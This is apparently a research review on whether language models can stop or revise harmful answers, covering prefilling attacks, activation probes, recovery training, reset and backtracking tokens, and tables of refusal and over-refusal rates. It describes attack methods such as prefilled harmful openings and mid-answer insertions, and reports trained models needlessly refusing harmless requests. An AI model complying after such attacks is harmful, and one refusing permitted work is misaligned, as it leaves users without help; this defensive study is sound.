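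The table shows results for Google's Gemma-2-9B. The harmful requests came from four test sets, and each answer began with 500 harmful tokens. The ordinary tasks came from seven sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The last column covers harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers refused or stopped | Ordinary tasks refused or stopped | Alarming but harmless requests refused or stopped |
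|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Header, then the model continues | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header, then a probe decides | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |

In the last two columns, the first row gives the model's own refusals, while the other rows give false alarms from the added checks. The safeguards therefore cause few extra refusals, but the table doesn't show that they lower the model's own 14% refusal rate.

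The probe also stopped nearly all harmful answers in the other open models, even after openings of 2,500 tokens. One of these was a small DeepSeek reasoning model, in which inserting the header produced fewer refusals. A simple classifier could identify the harm from this model's activations, but the model itself often did not refuse. After Gemma-2-9B was further trained on harmful answers, the probe still achieved a refusal rate of about 90%.

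A probe that ends a harmful answer stops the model from outside, so its success is evidence only that the harm was detected. When a model refuses after a header is inserted, it comes closer to revising its answer, because it writes the refusal itself, though with outside help.

### Concern without refusal

A model can also show signs of concern before it begins to answer, and then comply. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model, 20 harmless clinical questions and 20 unsafe clinical requests, including requests to fabricate trial data and to withhold information from patients. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six.

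The researchers used a second model to translate the first model's activations at each token into a short description in plain language. Its developers had trained this second model together with a third, which reconstructed the activations from the description alone. This training rewards descriptions that preserve information. A separate judge model then labelled each description as neutral, concerned or refusing, without seeing the original request.

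Concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all six unsafe requests it fulfilled, and none of the 20 harmless ones. Concern therefore did not predict whether the model would refuse an unsafe request. It continued while the model wrote both the refusals and the harmful answers. Signs of an explicit refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14 refused requests, but during writing they appeared in all 14 refusals and none of the six harmful answers.

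The sample is small, and the requests were openly unsafe. The descriptions may also reflect what the describing model learned about a topic in training, not what the activations contain. If the activations encode only a request to fabricate data, the describing model might add the ethical concern itself. The harmless questions show that it does not report danger for every input, but they can't rule out this problem because none involved an unsafe topic that might prompt it to add a concern.

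Hauke and colleagues conclude that the model appears to commit to refusing only when it starts writing, but their set-up gives a reason to doubt this. The model always chose its most likely token, so the request determined the answer. Its first word depended on computation at the last token of the prompt, which counts as reading. The descriptions came from layer 41 of 62, and later layers may have determined at that same token whether the model would refuse. The evidence for concern without refusal doesn't depend on when the model commits to refusing.

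### What happens while the model reads

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) more directly compared reading the prompt with writing the answer. They studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some later layers for some tokens to save computation. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time and FlexiDepth 41.67%. They then restored the skipped layers while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or during both. They also measured how often the model refused harmless requests from another test set.

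| When the skipped layers were restored | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| Only while reading | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| Only while writing | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| During both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Li and Harris call the reading phase "prefill", a standard engineering term for processing a prompt. This is unrelated to prefilling an answer to test whether a model recovers.

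Restoring full computation while the model read the request reduced harmful answers much more than restoring it while the model wrote its response. Some of this may reflect a general increase in refusals, because restoring full computation only during reading more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. But that can't be the whole explanation, since with both phases restored, harmful answers stayed rare and the model refused fewer harmless requests than FlexiDepth normally does.

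The way transformers work suggests two reasons for this result, and the experiment doesn't separate them. First, the model computes the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so restoring the skipped layers for the reading phase also restores them for the choice of that first token. Second, a left-to-right model doesn't revise its states for the prompt while it writes, so when the researchers restored only the writing phase, the model still used states from a reading that had skipped layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can't catch harm as it writes when it has read the request with all its layers.

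Li and Harris also found that recognising harm did not ensure a refusal. By layer 16, a probe on the last token of the prompt would rate a random harmful request as more dangerous than a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. Yet 62 of the 200 harmful prompts produced a positive danger reading at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals did not change, so refusal seldom depended on any one layer.

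### Is a readable signal one the model uses?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about harm, but not that any later step in the model depends on it. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the signal and its effect on refusal separately in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 base models with versions further trained as assistants.

To measure the effect, they took the model's state h at a given point in the network and converted it into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, as if the network ended there. They then compared tokens typical of refusing with tokens typical of complying:

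R(h) = ln Σ exp(zᵣ) − ln Σ exp(z_c)

The first sum runs over the refusal tokens r, and the second over the compliance tokens c. A higher R means that the state favours refusal more strongly. If part of a layer raises R more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, it helps turn the sign of harm into a refusal.

Probes could already identify harmful prompts in the base models, and further training did not consistently improve them. Training strengthened the step from harm to refusal in all 18 pairs. This step happened mainly in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token's state separately. The final quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the MLP blocks' positive effect before further training and 64% afterwards. A base model can therefore represent harm but have little tendency to refuse, which is consistent with the high rates of harmful answers that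 Qi and colleagues found in base models.

Interventions by Weng and colleagues suggest that trained models use the information. Altering attention outputs in earlier layers changed how strongly the final state favoured refusal, and resetting later MLP blocks to their original outputs removed a substantial part of that change. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment gives similar evidence, since activating the right feature could cause an immediate refusal.

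Whether a model's internal signal of harm affects its output seems to depend on where the model is in its response. In six reasoning models, probes could detect harm throughout the written reasoning, but the MLP blocks added little support for refusal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through that reasoning. Their contribution jumped when the model was about to begin its answer, whether or not it had reasoned first. The measure relies on particular words, so it may miss decisions to refuse that a model expresses differently in its reasoning. The experiment also didn't test models partway through a harmful answer.

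*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the direction in the activations that marks harm is almost at right angles to the change that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between them never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. This helps explain how a model could detect harm equally well in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others. Refusal may still depend on detection, because later layers can convert a signal in one direction into a change in another.

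### Errors in a user's text and in the model's own

Models show a similar gap with ordinary mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then checked whether the model reached the right result. When a user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, a model may correct the sum, but it may leave the same claim standing in its own answer. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

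blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's answer) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on tests ranging from trivial sums to multi-step math problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Because the errors were the same in both places, lack of knowledge cannot explain why models recovered from fewer of those in their own answers.

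However, putting the error in the user's message instead of the model's answer changes more than its apparent author, because a new assistant turn then follows the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two factors. The results of Any-Depth Alignment suggest that the new turn has an effect of its own, because inserting a new turn's header led models to refuse even though the harmful text remained in their part of the conversation.

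Tsui also measured the average difference between the activations of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, when an error was in their own answer and when it was in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the user-message state generally made the models correct more of their own errors. With the strongest shift, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote an assistant header before the correction, as if it were starting a new turn.

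Adding the single word "Wait" after the error had a similar effect, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It barely moved the activations along the direction that Tsui had identified, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Models may have learned in pretraining that people who write "wait" often go on to reconsider what they have just said.

The 64.5% figure applies to errors that an experimenter inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's errors, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may make many of their own errors because they don't know the right answer, in which case a new turn can't help much. Harmful answers may be more like the inserted errors, since a model that refuses a request when asked directly has shown that it can recognise the problem. Tsui did not test harmful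 content, so this is a conjecture.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to models seeing few corrections in training. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Further training on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B by 76%, even though few of the examples were about mathematics.

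## Can training teach a model to turn back in the middle of an answer?

Tsui's results suggest that models rarely correct their own mistakes because their training data contains few corrections. If the same is true of harmful answers, an obvious remedy is to train models on answers that start harmfully and then refuse. Several groups have tried this since 2024, using methods that leave the earlier text in place. Their models turn back far more often in tests that resemble the training, but less often when the harmful text is longer or appears somewhere the training did not cover. It is also unclear how often these models break off harmless answers.

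### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples, which teach a model to continue with a refusal after seeing a harmful request and the first tokens of a harmful answer. For a request about burgling a house, the resulting text might read, "Step 1: Choose a time when I cannot fulfill your request." Ordinary safety training rarely includes such incoherent text.

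The researchers took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, and trained it further on 256 of these combinations. They also included ordinary instructions x′ paired with the model's own original answers y′, so that it would keep answering harmless requests as before. The training minimises this loss:

0.2 × mean[−ln P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + 0.8 × mean[−ln P(y′ | x′)]

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random whole number from 1 to 100.

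In the first term, the harmful opening appears only as context, to the right of the bar. The model learns to predict the refusal, and its predictions of the opening don't count. If they did, the loss would have an extra part:

−ln P(h₁, …, h_k, r | x) = −ln P(h₁, …, h_k | x) − ln P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

Training could then reduce the loss by making the model more likely to begin the harmful answer.

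A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether the training loss includes the harmful opening. Suppose the opening has five tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.001, because it would normally refuse, and each of the other four 0.5. It then gives the first token of the refusal 0.01 and each of the next four 0.9. The opening would add 9.7 to the loss and these five refusal tokens 5.0, so about two thirds of the loss would come from text that the model should never write. If only the refusal counts, 4.6 of the remaining 5.0 comes from its first token, where the model has to turn back.

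### How well the examples work

Qi and colleagues tested the model on their 330 harmful requests, supplying harmful openings of different lengths for its answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after the extra training.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

After training, the failure rate rose only slightly as the opening got longer, but the longest opening in this test was well within the 100 tokens that the training covered. The training made the model slightly less useful for ordinary tasks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

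In two other tests, the model wrote its own opening. The first added text to the request, and this text had been optimised to make a compliant opening likely. The rate of harmful answers fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same 330 requests. The second varied the randomness settings used to generate answers, so that some would start without a refusal. The rate in that test fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

These results suggest that the training helps even when the model writes its own opening. But they don't show that the model turned back, because Qi and colleagues counted harmful answers, not changes of course. Half of the safety examples had no harmful opening, so the model may instead have learned to refuse at the start more often.

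The model also kept more of its safety when the researchers later trained it on harmless tasks, but training on harmful examples could still undo that safety.

### Other ways to train recovery

Two other groups published related methods in July 2024. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, identify a "refusal position bias" in safety training data that leaves models poorly prepared to refuse later in an answer. Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), has two parts. The first, like recovery examples, trains the model to give a safe response after a harmful opening. The second trains it to switch to a refusal at every position in a harmful answer. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model about 200 places to practise turning back, compared with one in a recovery example. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and Mistral models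 in six attack scenarios and report large gains in safety.

*Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how soon a model turns back. Its test gives a model the beginning of a harmful answer, marked as the model's own, and checks whether the model steers away from the harm. Ten popular models varied widely in this ability. The researchers then automatically generated 750,000 pairs of answers for preference training that emphasized timely correction. Such pairs can teach a model that it is better to stop after 20 tokens than after 80, which matters when the user can read everything before the refusal. The researchers report that Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B became better at correcting course and resisting attacks, without losing general ability.

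A later method also addresses cases where the model doesn't turn back. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* criticises direct preference optimisation as a way to teach refusal. It proposes training models to refuse after partly unsafe answers while also removing the models' harmful knowledge. If the removal works, an answer the model continues should be less useful to someone seeking to cause harm.

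### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples place the harmful text at the start, but a model can also start producing it later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. They then designed a training method for these cases.

For each training request, the method creates 32 unfinished answers, each with the harmful passage at a different point in the refusal. It looks for the one from which the model is most inclined to continue the harm. For an unfinished answer s, the score is:

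margin(s) = (1/T) × ln P(next T harmful tokens | s) − max over r′ of [(1/|r′|) × ln P(r′ | s)]

Here r′ is one of four short refusals, and |r′| is its length in tokens. The first term measures how readily the model continues the harmful passage, and the second measures how readily it starts its preferred refusal. Suppose the model gives each harmful token a probability of 0.6 in two unfinished answers. It gives each token of its preferred refusal a probability of 0.1 in the first answer and 0.4 in the second. The margins are about 1.8 and 0.4, so the method picks the first answer. The model then learns to write the full refusal from where that answer stops.

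The researchers compared this method with training on ordinary refusals and on simplified recovery examples, in which every harmful opening had 50 tokens. All three used the same source of safety data. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful, with harmful passages of 25 or 100 tokens.

| Training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
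|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Hardest of 32 positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row shows that seeing more refusals is not enough. The model needs examples in which the refusal follows harmful text.

Recovery examples helped in both tests, but less when the harmful text came inside a refusal. After recovery training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time with 50-token openings and 20.6% of the time with 75-token openings. The training had used only 50-token openings, so the model's learned ability to recover seems partly tied to that length. Training with varied lengths, as in Qi and colleagues' original method, may reduce this problem.

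Inside refusals, training on the hardest positions worked much better than training on recovery examples. But when the harmful text came first, it led to more harmful answers from Gemma-2-9B at every length.

Even on Llama-2, the model trained on the hardest positions failed 21.2% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, compared with 5.9% when the same amount of harmful text followed part of a refusal. The model may have learned to resume a refusal already in its context, which is easier than starting one after nothing but harmful text. Or it may have done best in the situation it was trained on. A test that inserted harmful text into an ordinary harmless answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

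Lyu and colleagues also tried four common attacks that change only the user's request. The most successful attack produced harmful answers to 34.5% of requests before training and 2.5% afterwards. They compared the trained model only with the original, so these results don't show whether choosing the hardest position helped more than ordinary recovery examples would have.

In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) similarly report that short insertions at any point in an answer can substantially change how safely a model continues. They therefore simulate such disturbances and train the model on the resulting trajectories. According to their paper, this helps models withstand both disturbances in the middle of an answer and attacks on its first few tokens.

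A listing of their benchmark results gives attack success rates of 0% on requests from the training collection and 0%, 1.56% and 8% on three other collections. The listing has no results for a model without this training, so the figures don't show how much the training contributed.

Park and Kim also measured how closely models' internal states matched directions in the activations associated with refusal. The closeness of the match did not predict whether a model would withstand a disturbance. This is another reason to test recovery by examining what a model writes after a disturbance, instead of inferring it from the model's activations.

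### Making the decision before the answer

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They argue that if the first part of a response largely determines the rest, developers should put an explicit safety decision there. Their model therefore assesses the request and decides whether to comply before it replies.

The method is designed for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The model makes a new decision at every turn, so it can change course when a later message reveals the purpose of earlier ones.

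The researchers tried two kinds of reward. The simpler one rewards the model when its final decision is "refuse" for a conversation known to be harmful or "comply" for one known to be harmless. The model must also write a reply, because otherwise it could earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then stopping. The other reward comes from a separate model that judges the reply, and this version allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

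Training with the simpler reward raised the average share of safe replies across five test sets from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Using the assessment and decision format without training raised it only to 66.3% and 71.8%. The trained models did worst on attacks written by people, where Llama's share of safe replies rose from 38.0% to 58.5%.

Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the format and retrained Llama. When they removed the decision, safety fell on every test set, and on attacks written by people the model was less safe than the original. It still assessed the user's intent, so reflecting on possible harm was not enough without an explicit choice. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less but made needless refusals more common. This fits the distinction between detection and revision, though here both steps come before the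 reply.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler early defence that needs no extra training. The researchers collect a model's refusals, record their opening tokens, and make every answer begin with one of those tokens. For Llama-2, the token is usually "I", which can lead to "I cannot" or to a helpful answer. They force only one token because longer openings would restrict harmless answers too much.

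Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening, to stop later training from undoing a model's safety. Their method reduces the weight of a training example at each token as the new model's prediction moves away from the original model's:

weight = 2 / [1 + (P_new / P_original)^β]

Both probabilities are for the token in the training example, and β sets the strength of the protection. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as before. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls from 1 to about 0.02. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, it falls only to about 0.89. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time without this protection and 4.6% with it.

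Early defences and recovery training leave different gaps. An early assessment can miss harm that appears only as the model writes, as in the word puzzle that Claude 3.5 Haiku solved before it detected the danger. Ma and colleagues' method decides only once in a reply, and its protection weakens when harmful text follows that decision. The researchers do not try to defend against attackers who can write in the model's turn. That is reasonable for a service that accepts only user messages, but not for a downloadable model whose users control the whole context.

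Recovery training addresses harmful text already in the answer, but it may do little when each part of a reply looks harmless and only the whole conversation reveals the danger. It also can't remove anything the user has already read. Developers could combine recovery training with an explicit decision at the start, since a model that makes such a decision can still learn to turn back later.

### Does the model recognise harm?

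A model can do well in these tests without recognising harm in any general sense. It may have learned that text resembling dangerous instructions usually comes before a refusal. In the training data of Qi and colleagues, all the harmful openings lead to refusals, while the harmless examples are ordinary instructions with complete, helpful answers. A rule such as "refuse after alarming text" would therefore fit the data nearly as well as a real understanding of what could hurt someone.

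The trained models did not just memorise the harmful requests in their training data, because they also gave more safe replies to unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues took all their harmful training requests from AdvBench and also tested the models on a separate collection, HarmBench. With the simpler reward, Llama's share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, and Qwen's from 52.5% to 97.6%. The models also improved on three test sets with attack methods they had not seen in training. But new harmful requests still tend to look alarming, so these results can't show whether the models recognise harm or only react to alarming language.

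Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, provide a better test. Ma and colleagues used two collections of these, XSTest and XSB. The table compares needless refusals with average safety across the five harmful test sets. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on refusals and helpful replies without the decision format.

| Model and training | Safe replies | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
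|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama, decision, simpler reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, decision, judge's reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.9% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, decision, simpler reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, decision, judge's reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

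The trained models refused many more harmless requests than the originals did. With the simpler reward, both refused more than half of the XSB requests. Ordinary fine-tuning also increased needless refusals, so the decision format is not the only cause. At least some of the safety improvement seems to come from the models being more cautious about anything that looks dangerous.

Half of the training conversations were harmless, and the models lost reward for refusing them. The researchers took these from a general collection of chats and matched them to the harmful ones in length and surface form, but their topics may have been less alarming. Adding more of them reduced needless refusals only slightly. Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones might help more, because a model could not handle them correctly by reacting to the topic alone.

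XSTest and XSB measure whether a model refuses a request, but not whether it abandons a harmless answer halfway through. Training a model to refuse at any point gives it more chances to make that mistake. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly starting a refusal at each token. It would then break off about 1% of 1,000-token answers, which could leave a user with half a computer program or first-aid procedure.

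Tan, Dong and colleagues report in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* that earlier defences that act while a model is writing often reject harmless content, which limits their use where harmful and harmless information occur together. An answer about preventing poisoning, for example, may have to name a poison and describe its effects before it explains what to do. Their method therefore tracks risk over a sequence.

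Some models have internal information that could help them better distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound alarming. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues' probe stopped far fewer alarming but harmless requests than the model itself refused. Recovery training may not teach a model to use that information, but the result suggests that detecting harm doesn't have to lead to needless refusals.

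A more direct test would give recovery-trained models pairs of unfinished answers with similar words and lengths, where only one answer in each pair would help someone cause harm. For example, one might explain how to recognise a dangerous chemical reaction and get away from it, while the other explained how to produce it. Researchers could count how often the model breaks off each kind. A model that has learned to recognise harm should stop the harmful answer and finish the safe one, even when both begin with the same alarming sentence.

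## Does letting a model discard what it has written make it safer?

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening, but the user can still read that opening. Several groups have therefore let models, or the systems that run them, delete text. Harmful answers became rarer in all of their main tests. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from deletion itself. Models often delete text that wasn't harmful, and a fresh attempt after a deletion helps much less if nothing steers it.

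### How the reset token works

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* introduced the reset token. After writing it, the model starts its answer again, and the user receives only the new version. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, reasoned that it may be easier to recognise a harmful answer once part of it exists than to prevent every such answer in advance.

Each request in the training data has a safe answer and an unsafe one. Developers usually discard the unsafe answers at this stage. Zhang and colleagues instead cut each unsafe answer off at a random point and had a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judge the opening. If the classifier did not find the opening unsafe, they tried another cut. They wanted the model to reset as soon as an answer became recognisably unsafe, but not before.

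Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning. For a request x, a safe answer s and an unsafe opening h, the loss is:

−ln P(reset, s | x, h) − ln P(s | x)

The first term teaches the model to follow the unsafe opening with the reset token and the safe answer. The second is ordinary training on the safe answer. As with recovery examples, the unsafe opening appears only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

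The second stage is direct preference optimisation, with two kinds of pair:

- To encourage useful resets, the preferred answer is the unsafe opening, the reset token and the safe answer. The rejected one is the complete unsafe answer.
- To discourage needless resets, the preferred answer is the complete safe answer. The rejected one is the beginning of that safe answer, the reset token and the unsafe answer.

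In the first pair, both answers begin with h, so the probability of h cancels out when the training compares them. If c is the rest of the unsafe answer:

ln P(h, reset, s | x) − ln P(h, c | x) = ln P(reset, s | x, h) − ln P(c | x, h)

The pair therefore teaches the model what to do after the unsafe opening, but doesn't directly change how likely the model is to write that opening. The safe opening cancels out of the second pair in the same way. An ordinary preference pair compares a whole safe answer with a whole unsafe one, so it does train the model to avoid unsafe openings.

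### Results on 1,033 harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, because earlier safety training would have made the method's effect harder to see. They used 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers and 1,367 pairs about safety. In a preliminary trial, an even mix of the two made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. The baselines used the same data but no resets.

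The test requests came from four public collections. The models always chose the likeliest token, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

| Training | Gemma, unsafe | Gemma, resets | Llama, unsafe | Llama, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, baseline | 10.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| Supervised only, with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Supervised and preference, baseline | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
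| Supervised and preference, with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

After both stages, Llama gave about 15 unsafe answers with resets and 54 without, while Gemma gave about 63 with resets and 112 without. The abstract gives Llama's baseline rate as 6.1%, even in the final version of the paper, presented at a conference in 2025, but the table in that version gives 5.2% or 5.3%, depending on the baseline. The 6.1% is probably a mistake, since it is also Gemma's rate with resets. If so, resets reduced Llama's unsafe answers by a factor of about three and a half, not four.

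One weakness of the test is that Llama Guard 2 both selected the unsafe openings for training and graded the answers. The models may have learned to satisfy this classifier in particular. The baselines also learned from data the classifier had filtered, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem.

Resets helped more when the models sampled their tokens at random. Llama's baseline then gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the version with resets. Random sampling can start an answer badly even if the model would usually refuse, so the ability to start again should be most useful here. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each request, the baseline gave at least one unsafe answer for 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the version with resets.

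Supervised training alone did little because the models hardly ever reset, even though it had taught them how. When the researchers prefilled a compliant opening, the supervised version of Llama reset 66.7% of the time and gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the baseline. In the ordinary test, where the model wrote its own openings, it gave about 50 unsafe answers and reset about twice.

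This gap could arise because models stick more firmly to text they wrote themselves. It could also arise because a model that usually refuses will go wrong mainly on requests whose harm it does not recognise, and it may be no better at recognising the harm halfway through its response. Prefilling, by contrast, starts the response to every request with harmful text, including requests whose harm the model recognises.

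### Recovery or delayed refusal?

After preference training, Llama reset in about 515 of the 1,033 tests, although its baseline gave only 54 unsafe answers. Gemma reset in about 626, and its baseline gave 112. Even if resets had caught every unsafe baseline answer, those catches would make up only about a tenth of Llama's resets and under a fifth of Gemma's.

The models may have begun harmful answers more often than the baselines did, since the preference pairs did not directly train how an answer starts. Or they may have reset after writing harmless text, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge happens.

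Another of their experiments suggests how often a reset made a difference. They subtracted 20 from the reset token's score before the model chose each token, which divided the token's odds by almost 500 million. Llama's rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, an increase of about 15 answers. Without the change, the model would have reset 515 times, so in nearly all of those cases it still gave a safe answer when it could no longer reset. The 3% is also lower than the baseline's 5.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from changes in how the model answered rather than from resets.

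The published examples are consistent with this. When asked for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence, the baseline agreed and wrote more than 200 tokens. The model with resets wrote "Sure," and reset at once, then asked what the user wanted "in a non-violent way". When asked for a tutorial on spreading fake news, it replied that it might not be the best person to write one and suggested that the user try, then reset and refused. The researchers present this as a correct reset from an unsafe answer, but the discarded text contained nothing dangerous. In another example, the model had already refused, then reset and refused again. In a fourth, it wrote a long message threatening an actor and never reset.

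Zhang and colleagues do not report how far into their answers the models usually reset, but the slowdown from resetting allows a rough estimate. On these safety requests, resets reduced the number of useful tokens per second by about 12%. If the text a user receives averages 100 tokens, the model writes about 114 and discards 14. Half of the answers contain a reset, so each reset discards about 27 tokens on average. This puts the typical reset in the first few dozen tokens, where ordinary safety training also has most of its effect. The estimate assumes that answers with and without resets are equally long, and an average doesn't rule out a few late resets.

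On ordinary harmful requests, most resets look more like delayed refusals than recoveries. The model writes a few words and then refuses, as it probably would have anyway. The prefilled test gives better evidence of recovery because each response starts with text that complies with the request. After preference training, Llama reset in 98.9% of prefilled cases and gave unsafe answers in 2.6%.

The design of the preference pairs may explain the needless resets. In the pair meant to discourage them, the rejected answer ends with unsafe text, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending without learning to avoid the reset. No pair compares a safe answer with one that is safe both before and after a reset. Such pairs would directly discourage refusing twice, and Zhang and colleagues mention them as a possibility but did not explore it.

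### Delays and false alarms

Resets made users wait about a second longer, on average, for the first token of the final response. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's score removed most of the delay and lost throughput, while safety stayed similar. This is another sign that many resets were unnecessary.

On everyday requests the models virtually never reset, and their scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, changed little. It rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma. Everyday requests are an easy test of false alarms, however, because few of them sound dangerous. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applied the reset method to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model with resets refused more of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest, and it was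 less safe when researchers inserted flawed reasoning at the start. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, so it would be good to have it repeated by someone else. (*Self-ReSET* (2026) also trains recovery within a model's reasoning.)

The one-second figure understates the problem for a chatbot that displays its answer as it writes, because a reset can discard everything so far and the system can't predict when one will happen. If it shows the text immediately, the user may read something that then disappears. Waiting until the answer is finished avoids this, but a 500-token answer written at 50 tokens per second then takes ten seconds to appear, even when the model never resets.

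### Replacing only the faulty passage

Starting again is wasteful when most of an answer is good. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and one offensive comment. Its method keeps the code and replaces the comment. After writing a faulty passage, the model produces a token that identifies the broken rule, copies out the passage, produces a second token, writes a replacement, and continues. Because each rule has its own token, developers can adjust how readily a model corrects particular kinds of text. For instance, a medical researcher could turn off a rule against giving medical information.

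To create training data, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which a normal answer turns harmful, together with a correction for each harmful passage. Some of the faults are slight. In one sample, an answer about good leaders calls the leader "he", and the correction changes this to "they".

They then tested Gemma-2-9B on 100 prefilled answers that began helpfully and turned toxic. The ordinary model continued harmfully in 52% of cases, the version with resetting in 45%, and the version with BSAFE in 9%. The gap between 45% and 9% is not decisive, because the 45% may not describe the reset token. The paper attributes the resetting method to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples add a refusal and delete nothing. The test answers also resembled BSAFE's own training data. On a separate set of 300 harmful requests, BSAFE reduced harmful continuations from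 61.0% to 5.7%, but that test did not include a comparison with resetting.

BSAFE has two drawbacks. The model has to write every faulty passage twice, which takes time and leaves two copies in its context. The training data also made ordinary answers worse, although scores on two mathematics tests hardly changed. In the team's next paper, a judge model compared chat answers from a model trained on BSAFE's data with those from a standard model, and the BSAFE model won only 28.2% of the comparisons.

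That next paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025), simplifies the correction. The model writes one token that names the kind of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to remove. The system removes that many tokens, counting back from this signal, from what the user sees, and the model continues. The researchers also reversed the way they made training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so that the original answer shows how the text should continue once the passage is gone. With this data, chat quality stayed about the same as the standard model's.

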